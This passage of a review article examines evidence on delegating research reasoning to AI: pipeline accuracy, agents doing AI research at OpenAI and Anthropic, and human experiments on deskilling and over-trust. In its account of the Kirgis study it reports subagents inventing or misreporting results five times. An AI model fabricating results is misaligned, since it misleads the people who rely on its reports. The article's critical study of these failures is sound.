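If Tang and colleagues' rates hold and the errors are independent, about 92% of the relevant studies would get through the search and both rounds of screening (0.95 × 0.969 × 0.995). Each detail the reviewers wanted would have about an 88% chance of appearing correctly in the final table. The true figures may be a little higher, because a study with a vague abstract is likely to be hard for both the search and the screener to catch, so the losses would overlap.

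A search with an average sensitivity of 95% may find enough studies for a sound conclusion if the ones it misses resemble the rest, but perhaps not if it tends to miss a particular kind, such as small trials with disappointing results. Readers can't determine from the average which kinds of studies are missing.

Steps are harder to vouch for when they are combined in new ways. Elicit's Research Agent also reads patents, regulatory databases, company data and the web, but the accuracy figures come from published health research, where papers report their methods in fairly standard ways. An extraction step that does well on trial reports could do much worse on a press release written to hide a failure. After testing, the healthcare agency's staff decided they didn't need to review every search by hand. That's reasonable for the kinds of search they tested, but it could become risky if people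 start asking the tool different kinds of questions.

Elicit has tried to measure the quality of larger pieces of reasoning with BioDecisionBench, its own benchmark of drug-industry decisions. Elicit's Research Agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. Elicit's announcement also describes models "trained on" the benchmark. If the phrase has its usual meaning, the comparison is biased in Elicit's favor. A report can also cover most of the key considerations but weigh them badly.

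### Research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI laboratories have published figures on a wider range of research work. They delegate much of it as whole tasks and leave the agent to work out the steps. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finished such tasks without human help. The estimates varied greatly with the type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From August to mid-October, agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models.

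One likely reason is that somebody watching a training run knows roughly which signs of trouble to look for, while serving code has to work with many other parts of a large system. Whatever the reason, a single success rate for "research" would be a poor guide to either job. A workflow that needed both would be limited mainly by the job done less well.

OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long a person would need:

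| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates fall more slowly with length than a constant failure rate would predict. If 46% of the shorter tasks succeed, a constant rate implies that about 21% of tasks twice as long should succeed. Agents may become less likely to fail as they go on, or researchers may hand over only the long tasks that suit an agent. Zhao described this kind of ambiguity. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be purely a gain in ability.

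A success rate below one half can still be useful when attempts require few resources and failures are easy to spot. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But the people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, although they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

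Building on earlier results saves agents work when those results are right, but it can also spread mistakes. In October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. It withdrew the three because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

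That suggests delegated work can add up to faster progress overall, at least where progress is easy to measure. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Two projects with all the engineering done

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar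 kinds of data.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, graphics processors for experiments, and access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organizers fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable final drafts, but the agents did all the engineering themselves. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

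The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 and the one on tables 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when those ideas didn't work immediately. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

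The agents' reviewing step seemed to work. A separate agent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. It never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, it pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics didn't prove that nothing better existed. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. But the reviewer mixed the most damaging objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

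This result doesn't prove that the AI reviewer had good judgment, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its recommendation.

Splitting the work did help with a different kind of error. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case because it had been instructed to check their work. A second worker can check a reported number against the record of an experiment, but has no comparable way to check a decision to abandon a whole approach.

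Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures. That agent did better in finding a real dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas before it had tested any of them properly.

Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Stronger models have appeared since, and the interviews at OpenAI suggest that agents now contribute some research ideas. The finding about engineering is therefore likely to hold longer than the finding about judgment.

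The failure is still a problem for anyone who judges a workflow by the accuracy of its parts. The literature search, the experiments and perhaps the review could have scored well in an evaluation like Tang and colleagues', and the papers would have been just as bad. A developer could add a step for deciding whether to start again, but testing it would require a set of projects in which experts agree on when the researchers should have started again.

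## Experiments on people who delegate their reasoning

In Kirgis and colleagues' projects, a person had to notice that the agents had abandoned their ideas too early. Someone who delegates most of their research might lose the ability to notice this, or never acquire it. They might also accept wrong answers that they would have avoided on their own, or collect evidence for only one side of a question.

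These three harms call for different experiments. To measure ability, researchers have to take the AI away and then test people. To measure how readily people accept wrong answers, they need an AI that makes mistakes when the researchers choose. To measure one-sidedness, they have to track what people look for and read, since it can occur even if everything the AI tells them is true.

### Practicing with answers or with hints

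*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial of AI in mathematics lessons, held in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. Some students practiced with a plain chat version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest without AI. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students then took a test without AI.

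KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with students who practiced without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% more | About the same |

The plain chatbot seemed to help students when judged only by their practice scores. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used it as a "crutch".

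This trial comes close to isolating the step that students delegated, because those with the plain chatbot could have it solve a problem for them, while those given hints still had to find the solution themselves. The hints removed the harm to learning but didn't measurably improve it, even though students who had them solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI.

### Learning a programming library

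Experienced adults can miss out on learning in a similar way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half got a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, then took a quiz without AI on understanding the concepts, reading the code and finding bugs in it.

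People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than people without it. Shen and Tamkin report this as a difference of 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738). It was widest on the debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. People also need debugging skills to supervise code that an AI has written.

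The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had it by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
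| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last group delegated the coding much as the first group did, but then used the assistant to check their understanding. This result comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Only the overall comparison between people with and without the assistant was randomized.

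Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which may have encouraged them to delegate more than they would when learning a library for their job. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap lasted.

Participants in any online experiment may use AI when they aren't supposed to. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, even after more explicit instructions. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and checked the recordings.

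### Losing an ability and never gaining it

The students and programmers were learning something new, so these trials measured whether they gained an ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats this as a separate question from how well people use the abilities they already have. In the controlled experiments it summarizes, AI often improves performance on the task at hand while people's ability to work without AI stays flat or falls, depending on how the interaction works. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale.

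Evidence that people lose abilities they already have is thinner. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it. That research was observational, so another change over the same period may explain the decline. A randomized trial would be hard to run because the loss might take months or years to appear, and some doctors would have to work without a useful tool.

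Using AI sometimes leaves people's ability roughly unchanged. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI but lost that advantage without it. An experienced reviewer who delegates the judging of trials already has that skill, and none of these randomized experiments tests whether it would fade.

### Does it matter which step people delegate?

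In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 papers with strong causal evidence on generative AI in education, 42 of them on tools for students. They found that using AI to support learning had a better record than using it to produce work, though neither consistently helped.

Several studies found that having AI produce the work harmed learning. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the coding task but showed limited understanding of the solutions.

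A third study, of an online mathematics platform, compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph-based problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, and on supervised tests they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. The study wasn't a randomized trial, but a general decline in effort or ability wouldn't easily explain why results for the two formats diverged.

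Studies that use AI to explain material, guide practice or give feedback have more mixed results. Walker and colleagues found immediate gains from general chatbots, tutors that ask questions and several other tools. Other studies found no advantage over static materials or ordinary practice software. Some gains lasted three days to a week, but one American school study found no significant improvement on a delayed test. There is no evidence yet about longer periods.

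In two of the newer studies, American college students who learned unfamiliar material with general chatbots then did better on tests taken without AI. Bastani and colleagues had found the opposite with a similar kind of tool. Walker and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because students used the chatbots differently. In one of the newer studies, students who mainly had the chatbot draft essays wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they wrote alone. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because students were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot for drafting or for studying.

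AI help can also replace a teacher's written help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes a study of 274 people in four areas of mathematics. People who saw ChatGPT's worked solutions had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Human tutors' solutions led to smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants were split across three conditions and four subjects, so each combination had only about 23 people. The result shows that seeing solutions isn't harmful in itself. People can learn a method by studying a worked solution, though they may only complete the exercise if they copy it.

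The design of a tool seems to matter too. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a learning tool that produced larger immediate gains than a plain assistant, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.56, 95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over a model that acted as a teacher was smaller and could have been chance (d = 0.34, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.82). Both comparison groups had AI, so these figures don't measure how the tool compares with studying without AI.

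*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in AI's effect between problem-solving and knowledge-acquisition tasks. Students can delegate the reasoning or do it themselves in either kind of task, so this result doesn't show whether it matters which step they delegate.

People probably learn less when they delegate the reasoning they are trying to learn. Asking for explanations or hints is safer and sometimes helps. A student who asks AI to explain blinding and then judges alone whether ten trials were double-blind will probably learn more than one who reads the AI's yes-or-no answers. The best evidence for this is the Turkish trial, in which the researchers decided what the chatbot would withhold.

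People's impressions are a poor guide to how much they learn with AI. Walker and colleagues found that students often reported a better experience with AI even when they learned no more.

Recordings of brain activity don't settle the question either. Kosmyna and colleagues' 2025 study of American undergraduates attracted attention for its evidence that brain activity differed when people wrote with AI. Such studies are small, and lower activity is hard to interpret because it might only mean that the person had less work to do. Only a later test without AI can show whether an ability is missing. Walker and colleagues count this study among those in which students did worse on such tests, but the brain recordings add little to that finding.

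### Following a wrong answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles in which a tempting answer comes to mind first, but a little thought shows that it is wrong. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people quickly answer 10.

Shaw and Nave used an adapted version to study cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately giving a task to a tool such as a calculator. In the first of three experiments, they randomly assigned 359 people in a laboratory to answer seven puzzles either alone or with an optional chat assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Which puzzles it got wrong varied at random.

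People with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. They missed more than half of the puzzles without it. A better measure is the drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points when the assistant was wrong. If all of that drop came from puzzles where people consulted it, wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

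The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it answered about 51% of the puzzles correctly, slightly more than people without it. This is because its right answers raised scores more than its wrong answers lowered them. It wasn't unreasonable for participants to trust the assistant, since nobody had told them it was so unreliable and they got no feedback. More worryingly, people with the assistant were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when the assistant gave them more wrong answers.

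A second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them a 30-second limit. On a puzzle without AI, accuracy was 46.9% without the limit and 32.6% with it. Under the time limit, people who used the assistant at least twice were right 71.3% of the time when it was right, which made up for the lack of time, but only 12.1% of the time when it was wrong.

Shaw calls the work "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A researcher reading a value extracted from a familiar kind of trial has knowledge and professional reasons to be careful that someone solving a puzzle may lack, but extracted values don't usually look wrong.

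### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran the closest follow-up to these experiments, though not a direct replication, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They note that it is hard to tell surrender from a good division of labor because following AI advice is often sensible. They therefore chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. These were about small visual details in films that online texts rarely mention, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

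In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, researchers randomly assigned participants to have AI advice or not. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could ask for advice declined 6%. The live AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, replacing the AI's live responses with wrong answers prepared in advance. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who could ask for advice declined 3%.

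In a further experiment with 812 people, when no money was at stake, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

The researchers picked these questions to defeat the AI, so the results can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Some stronger models often got most of the questions right, although all of those models failed on the hardest one. The results do show that a fluent answer can make people stop treating their own ignorance as a reason to wait. A workflow that fills every cell of a table could have the same effect, since readers may never consider that a paper leaves the question open.

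The name of the AI probably explains little of this. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, had 103 people judge 30 prepared answers, half labeled "ChatGPT" and half labeled "Computer". The researchers randomized which set of problems carried which label. People accepted 68.0% of the answers labeled ChatGPT and 63.4% of the others. The difference came mainly from correct answers to simple arithmetic problems, and it wasn't significant on the reflection puzzles. But "computer" also suggests reliable arithmetic, so a comparison with answers from a person might have turned out differently.

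### Getting people to check

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would resist wrong advice if they had a reason to. They randomly assigned 450 people either to an ordinary version or to one with payments and feedback. In the second version, each correct answer earned 20 cents and a chance at a $20 prize, and people learned immediately whether they had been right. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time with payments and feedback, compared with 20.0% without. Their accuracy improved as well:

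| Version | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payments and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Accuracy rose in every condition when money and feedback were added, and it rose most when people worked alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary version and about 19 points in the version with money and feedback, where it undid much of the improvement. The comparison is a little uncertain because each person answered only one puzzle without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback.

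Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of money alone. In their experiment with 843 people, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. With a reminder before each question, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Among participants with access to AI, the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. Participants without AI declined 41% of questions when money was at stake, so the incentive restored only a small part of AI users' caution.

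An easier method is to make people stop and think. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 questions on logic, data and the credibility of claims. Ren randomly assigned the students to work alone, consult ChatGPT, or consult it and then answer three short prompts. The prompts asked what the student's own reason for an answer was, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and what would make the student reject its recommendation.

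Students who used ChatGPT with the prompts accepted 39.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 62.4% for those who used ChatGPT without them. The prompts added about 18 seconds per question. Average accuracy was 65.8% when students worked alone, 72.4% with ChatGPT, and 75.1% with ChatGPT and the prompts, so AI seemed to help overall even though students accepted many of its wrong answers.

Those figures are inconsistent, however. Ren reports that 59% of final answers matched ChatGPT's in the group without prompts, and that ChatGPT was right 66.3% of the time. If these students accepted 62.4% of its wrong answers, they could have been right on at most about 51% of the questions, not the reported 72.4%. The group with prompts has a similar discrepancy. Either a figure is wrong or Ren didn't calculate one as the paper defines it. The prompts may well work, but the size of the effect needs confirmation.

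Another common suggestion is to work on a question before consulting AI. Walker and colleagues report that this can temper students' trust in it. But everyone in Ren's experiment gave a first answer before seeing ChatGPT's, and the group without prompts still accepted most of its wrong answers. An initial guess may not be enough if people never compare their reasons with the AI's.

Immediate feedback requires an answer key, which many of the questions Ought cared about don't have. Ren's prompts don't need one, so a builder could add them to a workflow before any important judgment. But the students answered them in a session of about 43 minutes. A researcher who sees the same three prompts every day might soon answer them as automatically as some programmers approve plans.

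### Looking for only one side

People can collect one-sided evidence even when a tool's answers are accurate. In the August 2022 question session, a reader asked Ought whether tools like Elicit could strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and whether this risk might outweigh the benefits. Better search would help people find papers that support their views, and automated reasoning could give them new arguments.

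James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, replied that the team considered this a potential harm. He said that some people end up with one-sided evidence by accident, because good reasoning is hard and takes time, while others look for it to support a belief.

For the first group, Ought wanted to make good reasoning at least as easy as finding one-sided evidence. When a user opened a paper's details, Elicit showed any possible critiques it had found from papers with different conclusions. It also didn't rank papers higher for having more citations, so that work by less famous authors had a better chance of appearing. Brady added that Elicit's first users were professional researchers, who cared about careful reasoning and so were less prone to accidental bias.

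He conceded that people in the second group might find Elicit slightly more useful than other tools for now. He expected this advantage to disappear as other search tools adopted language models. Better tools would also help everyone else expose misleading arguments.

The critiques are a sensible feature because they bring in disagreement the user didn't ask for. Ignoring citations is less relevant, since a varied group of authors can still share a conclusion. Brady should have given evidence for the claim about researchers, but didn't. Caring about careful reasoning probably helps people notice when a search favors one side, but they can still miss it.

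*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared people who researched controversial topics using ordinary web search with people who used a conversational search tool based on a language model. People's queries leaned more towards the views they already held when they used the conversational tool. This bias was stronger when the tool was set up to give answers that supported those views.

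This is a problem for Brady's division of people into those who seek one-sided evidence on purpose and those who end up with it because balanced research takes too long. The form of the tool can also lead people to one-sided evidence by changing what they ask. Someone who types a few keywords about caffeine and longevity may see studies on both sides, while someone who asks a chatbot why caffeine helps people live longer has already assumed that it does. People see critiques attached to individual papers only after they have framed the question.

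The experiment didn't test Elicit, whose 2022 version returned a list of papers rather than holding a conversation. People who are curious about a political topic may also search differently from professional researchers. The experiment may be more relevant to Elicit's newer agents, which begin with a description of what the user wants. This kind of bias is less likely in a systematic review, because the same criteria for including studies apply whether or not the user likes the results. It is much more likely to affect the doctoral student whose agent finds citations for a finished claim.

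A builder could add a step that rewrites each question neutrally, or one that searches for evidence for the opposite conclusion. To test such a step, researchers would need to record which evidence people end up with, because a tool could summarize every paper correctly and still show them only half the literature.

### People who wrote the procedure themselves

In all these experiments on AI assistance, the researchers supplied the AI, and participants asked it questions or read its answers. None tested people who had built the procedure they were delegating, as Ought wanted its users to do.

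Building a procedure could protect people's abilities. Someone who writes down how to judge whether a trial is double-blind has to work out what counts as evidence and what to do when two paragraphs conflict. This is closer to asking an assistant about concepts than to having it write all the code. They may also remember which step was hard to get right and check it more often.

Building a workflow could also make people trust its output too much, because they might see their own reasoning in it and feel they had already checked it. Even a good builder may get out of practice at judging trials after a year of leaving that to the workflow, and a colleague who installs the finished skill never had the practice of building it.

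An experiment could randomly assign graduate students to four groups. The first would judge trials by hand, the second would use a ready-made workflow, the third would write and test their own workflow, and the fourth would write a procedure but still judge trials by hand. The fourth group is needed because what people learn from writing the steps down could otherwise hide what they lose by no longer carrying them out. After several months, all the students would judge new trials without AI. Researchers could also plant errors in the workflows' output to see who caught them, and compare the evidence each group collected on a disputed question.

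## Surveys, usage records and developers' rules on delegated reasoning

Laboratory sessions are short, and participants know that researchers are watching. Surveys and usage records reflect ordinary work more closely. But researchers usually haven't assigned people to work with or without AI, so these sources are better for learning how people use AI than how it affects them.

### From doing the work to checking it

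For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks they had done with AI, ideally one where it created something, one where it supplied information and one where it gave advice. This produced 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically about it and rated, on five-point scales, their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output.

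People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. In the survey's statistical model, the odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, and about 30% higher for each extra point of people's confidence in doing the task alone.

People who trusted the AI were not necessarily careless. Someone who asks it to correct the spelling in an email may trust it because it rarely fails at that, and may be right not to think much about the result.

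Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed the effort that six kinds of thinking took. Their counts give these shares of the examples where each kind was relevant:

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Organizing and explaining ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
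| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | 16% |

Evaluation stands out because people often still had to check the AI's output. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for relevant laws found that it tended to make up information to agree with him, so he spent valuable time verifying its answers. Another participant said it took more effort to make the AI's code fit their own than to write the code themselves. Lee and colleagues describe a general shift from carrying out tasks to overseeing them, in which people gather less information but verify more of it.

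Many people didn't do this checking, or couldn't. Of the 319, 83 gave trust in the AI as a reason, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". Another 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know the subject. Only 13 said they thought critically to improve their own skills.

The survey could record only what people noticed about their own thinking, and some confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. Nearly 72% of participants were under 35, and people who had tried AI and given it up weren't eligible. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causes.

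### Why a correlation can't settle the question

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, looked for a link between AI use and critical thinking in surveys and interviews with 666 people. He treated cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do mental work, as a possible explanation for the link. According to a passage quoted by the podcast AI and You, younger participants depended more on AI and had lower critical thinking scores than older ones.

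Heavy use of AI might lower people's scores. But people who find critical thinking hard or tedious may turn to AI more often, which would produce the same pattern. Age also complicates the comparison, because older participants have had more time to study and work and might have scored higher even without chatbots.

A survey taken at one time can't show whether AI use weakens critical thinking, even if it measures offloading and however many people answer it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI use correlates with offloading at 0.7, and offloading correlates with critical thinking at −0.7. If AI use leads to offloading, which then weakens thinking, a simple linear model predicts a correlation of 0.7 × −0.7 = −0.49 between AI use and thinking. The model predicts the same correlation if weak thinking leads people to offload and offloading leads them to AI, or if a general habit of offloading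 both increases AI use and weakens thinking.

Researchers can do better by changing people's access to AI, as in the randomized trials, or by following the same people as their use of AI changes.

### Endoscopists who had got used to AI

Lee and colleagues mention a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described decades ago as an irony of automation. If a machine handles the routine cases, people lose the practice they need to handle the exceptions left to them.

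Colonoscopy is one of the few fields where researchers have looked for such a loss of skill among experts. During the examination, AI marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

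Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the AI tool arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

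In the same three months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI switched on, which is also lower than before the tool arrived. If the tool helps doctors find adenomas, this suggests that something else changed, perhaps the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so any loss may have mostly involved less dangerous growths.

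A trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Over 5,013 colonoscopies, they measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
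|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Their unadjusted rate was still higher after they stopped, but by then their patients were older and more often had symptoms, and almost no difference remained after adjustment. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to allow a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

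Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also didn't count polyps under 5 millimeters, so they could have missed a decline limited to smaller polyps. They cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although the doctors may have improved with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost ability only in the Polish study.

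I would therefore treat the Polish result as a reason to run better trials, not as an established effect. Spotting a polyp is also quick visual work that doctors repeat many times a day, so it resembles screening abstracts more than deciding whether a body of research supports a policy. Nobody has done a comparable study of researchers who let AI weigh their evidence.

### Mistaking a tool's output for understanding

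Someone could keep every ability and still misjudge how much they understand. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made this argument about scientists in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), drawing on evidence that people easily mistake knowledge they can access for their own. Many people feel that they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it.

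Messeri and Crockett expect AI to encourage this mistake. For example, someone who reads an accurate table of trials of iron supplements may feel that they understand why the trials disagree, although the table shows only that the trials disagree. A research group may believe it is exploring every plausible hypothesis when it is exploring only those its tools can test. Scientists may also think a tool is neutral, although its training data and its designers' choices favor some views over others. If many laboratories adopt the same tools, the questions and methods that suit those tools could crowd out the rest, and scientists might produce more research but understand less.

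In the paper, Messeri and Crockett argue from existing research and didn't test scientists who used AI. Shaw and Nave found that people solving puzzles were more confident with an assistant that was often wrong. This gives the argument some support, but the puzzle solvers weren't doing research.

Defenders of research tools can reply that scientists have always relied on other people's expertise. A biologist may use a statistics package without being able to derive its formulas, and trust a coauthor's chemistry. Researchers who read papers by hand can also wrongly believe they have covered everything. Elicit's search, for instance, found some suitable studies that human reviewers had missed.

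These replies are good for a single laboratory but weaker against the worry about many laboratories sharing a tool, because copies of a model often make the same mistakes.

Psychologists test the first illusion by asking people to rate their understanding, write an explanation, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower. Researchers could compare the drop in ratings between people who made their own table of trials and people who received one from an AI. If the drop is the same, AI isn't making this illusion worse.

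### What people hand over in conversations

People also ask AI whether a partner is treating them badly or what to write to an ex, and good answers depend on the person's own values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

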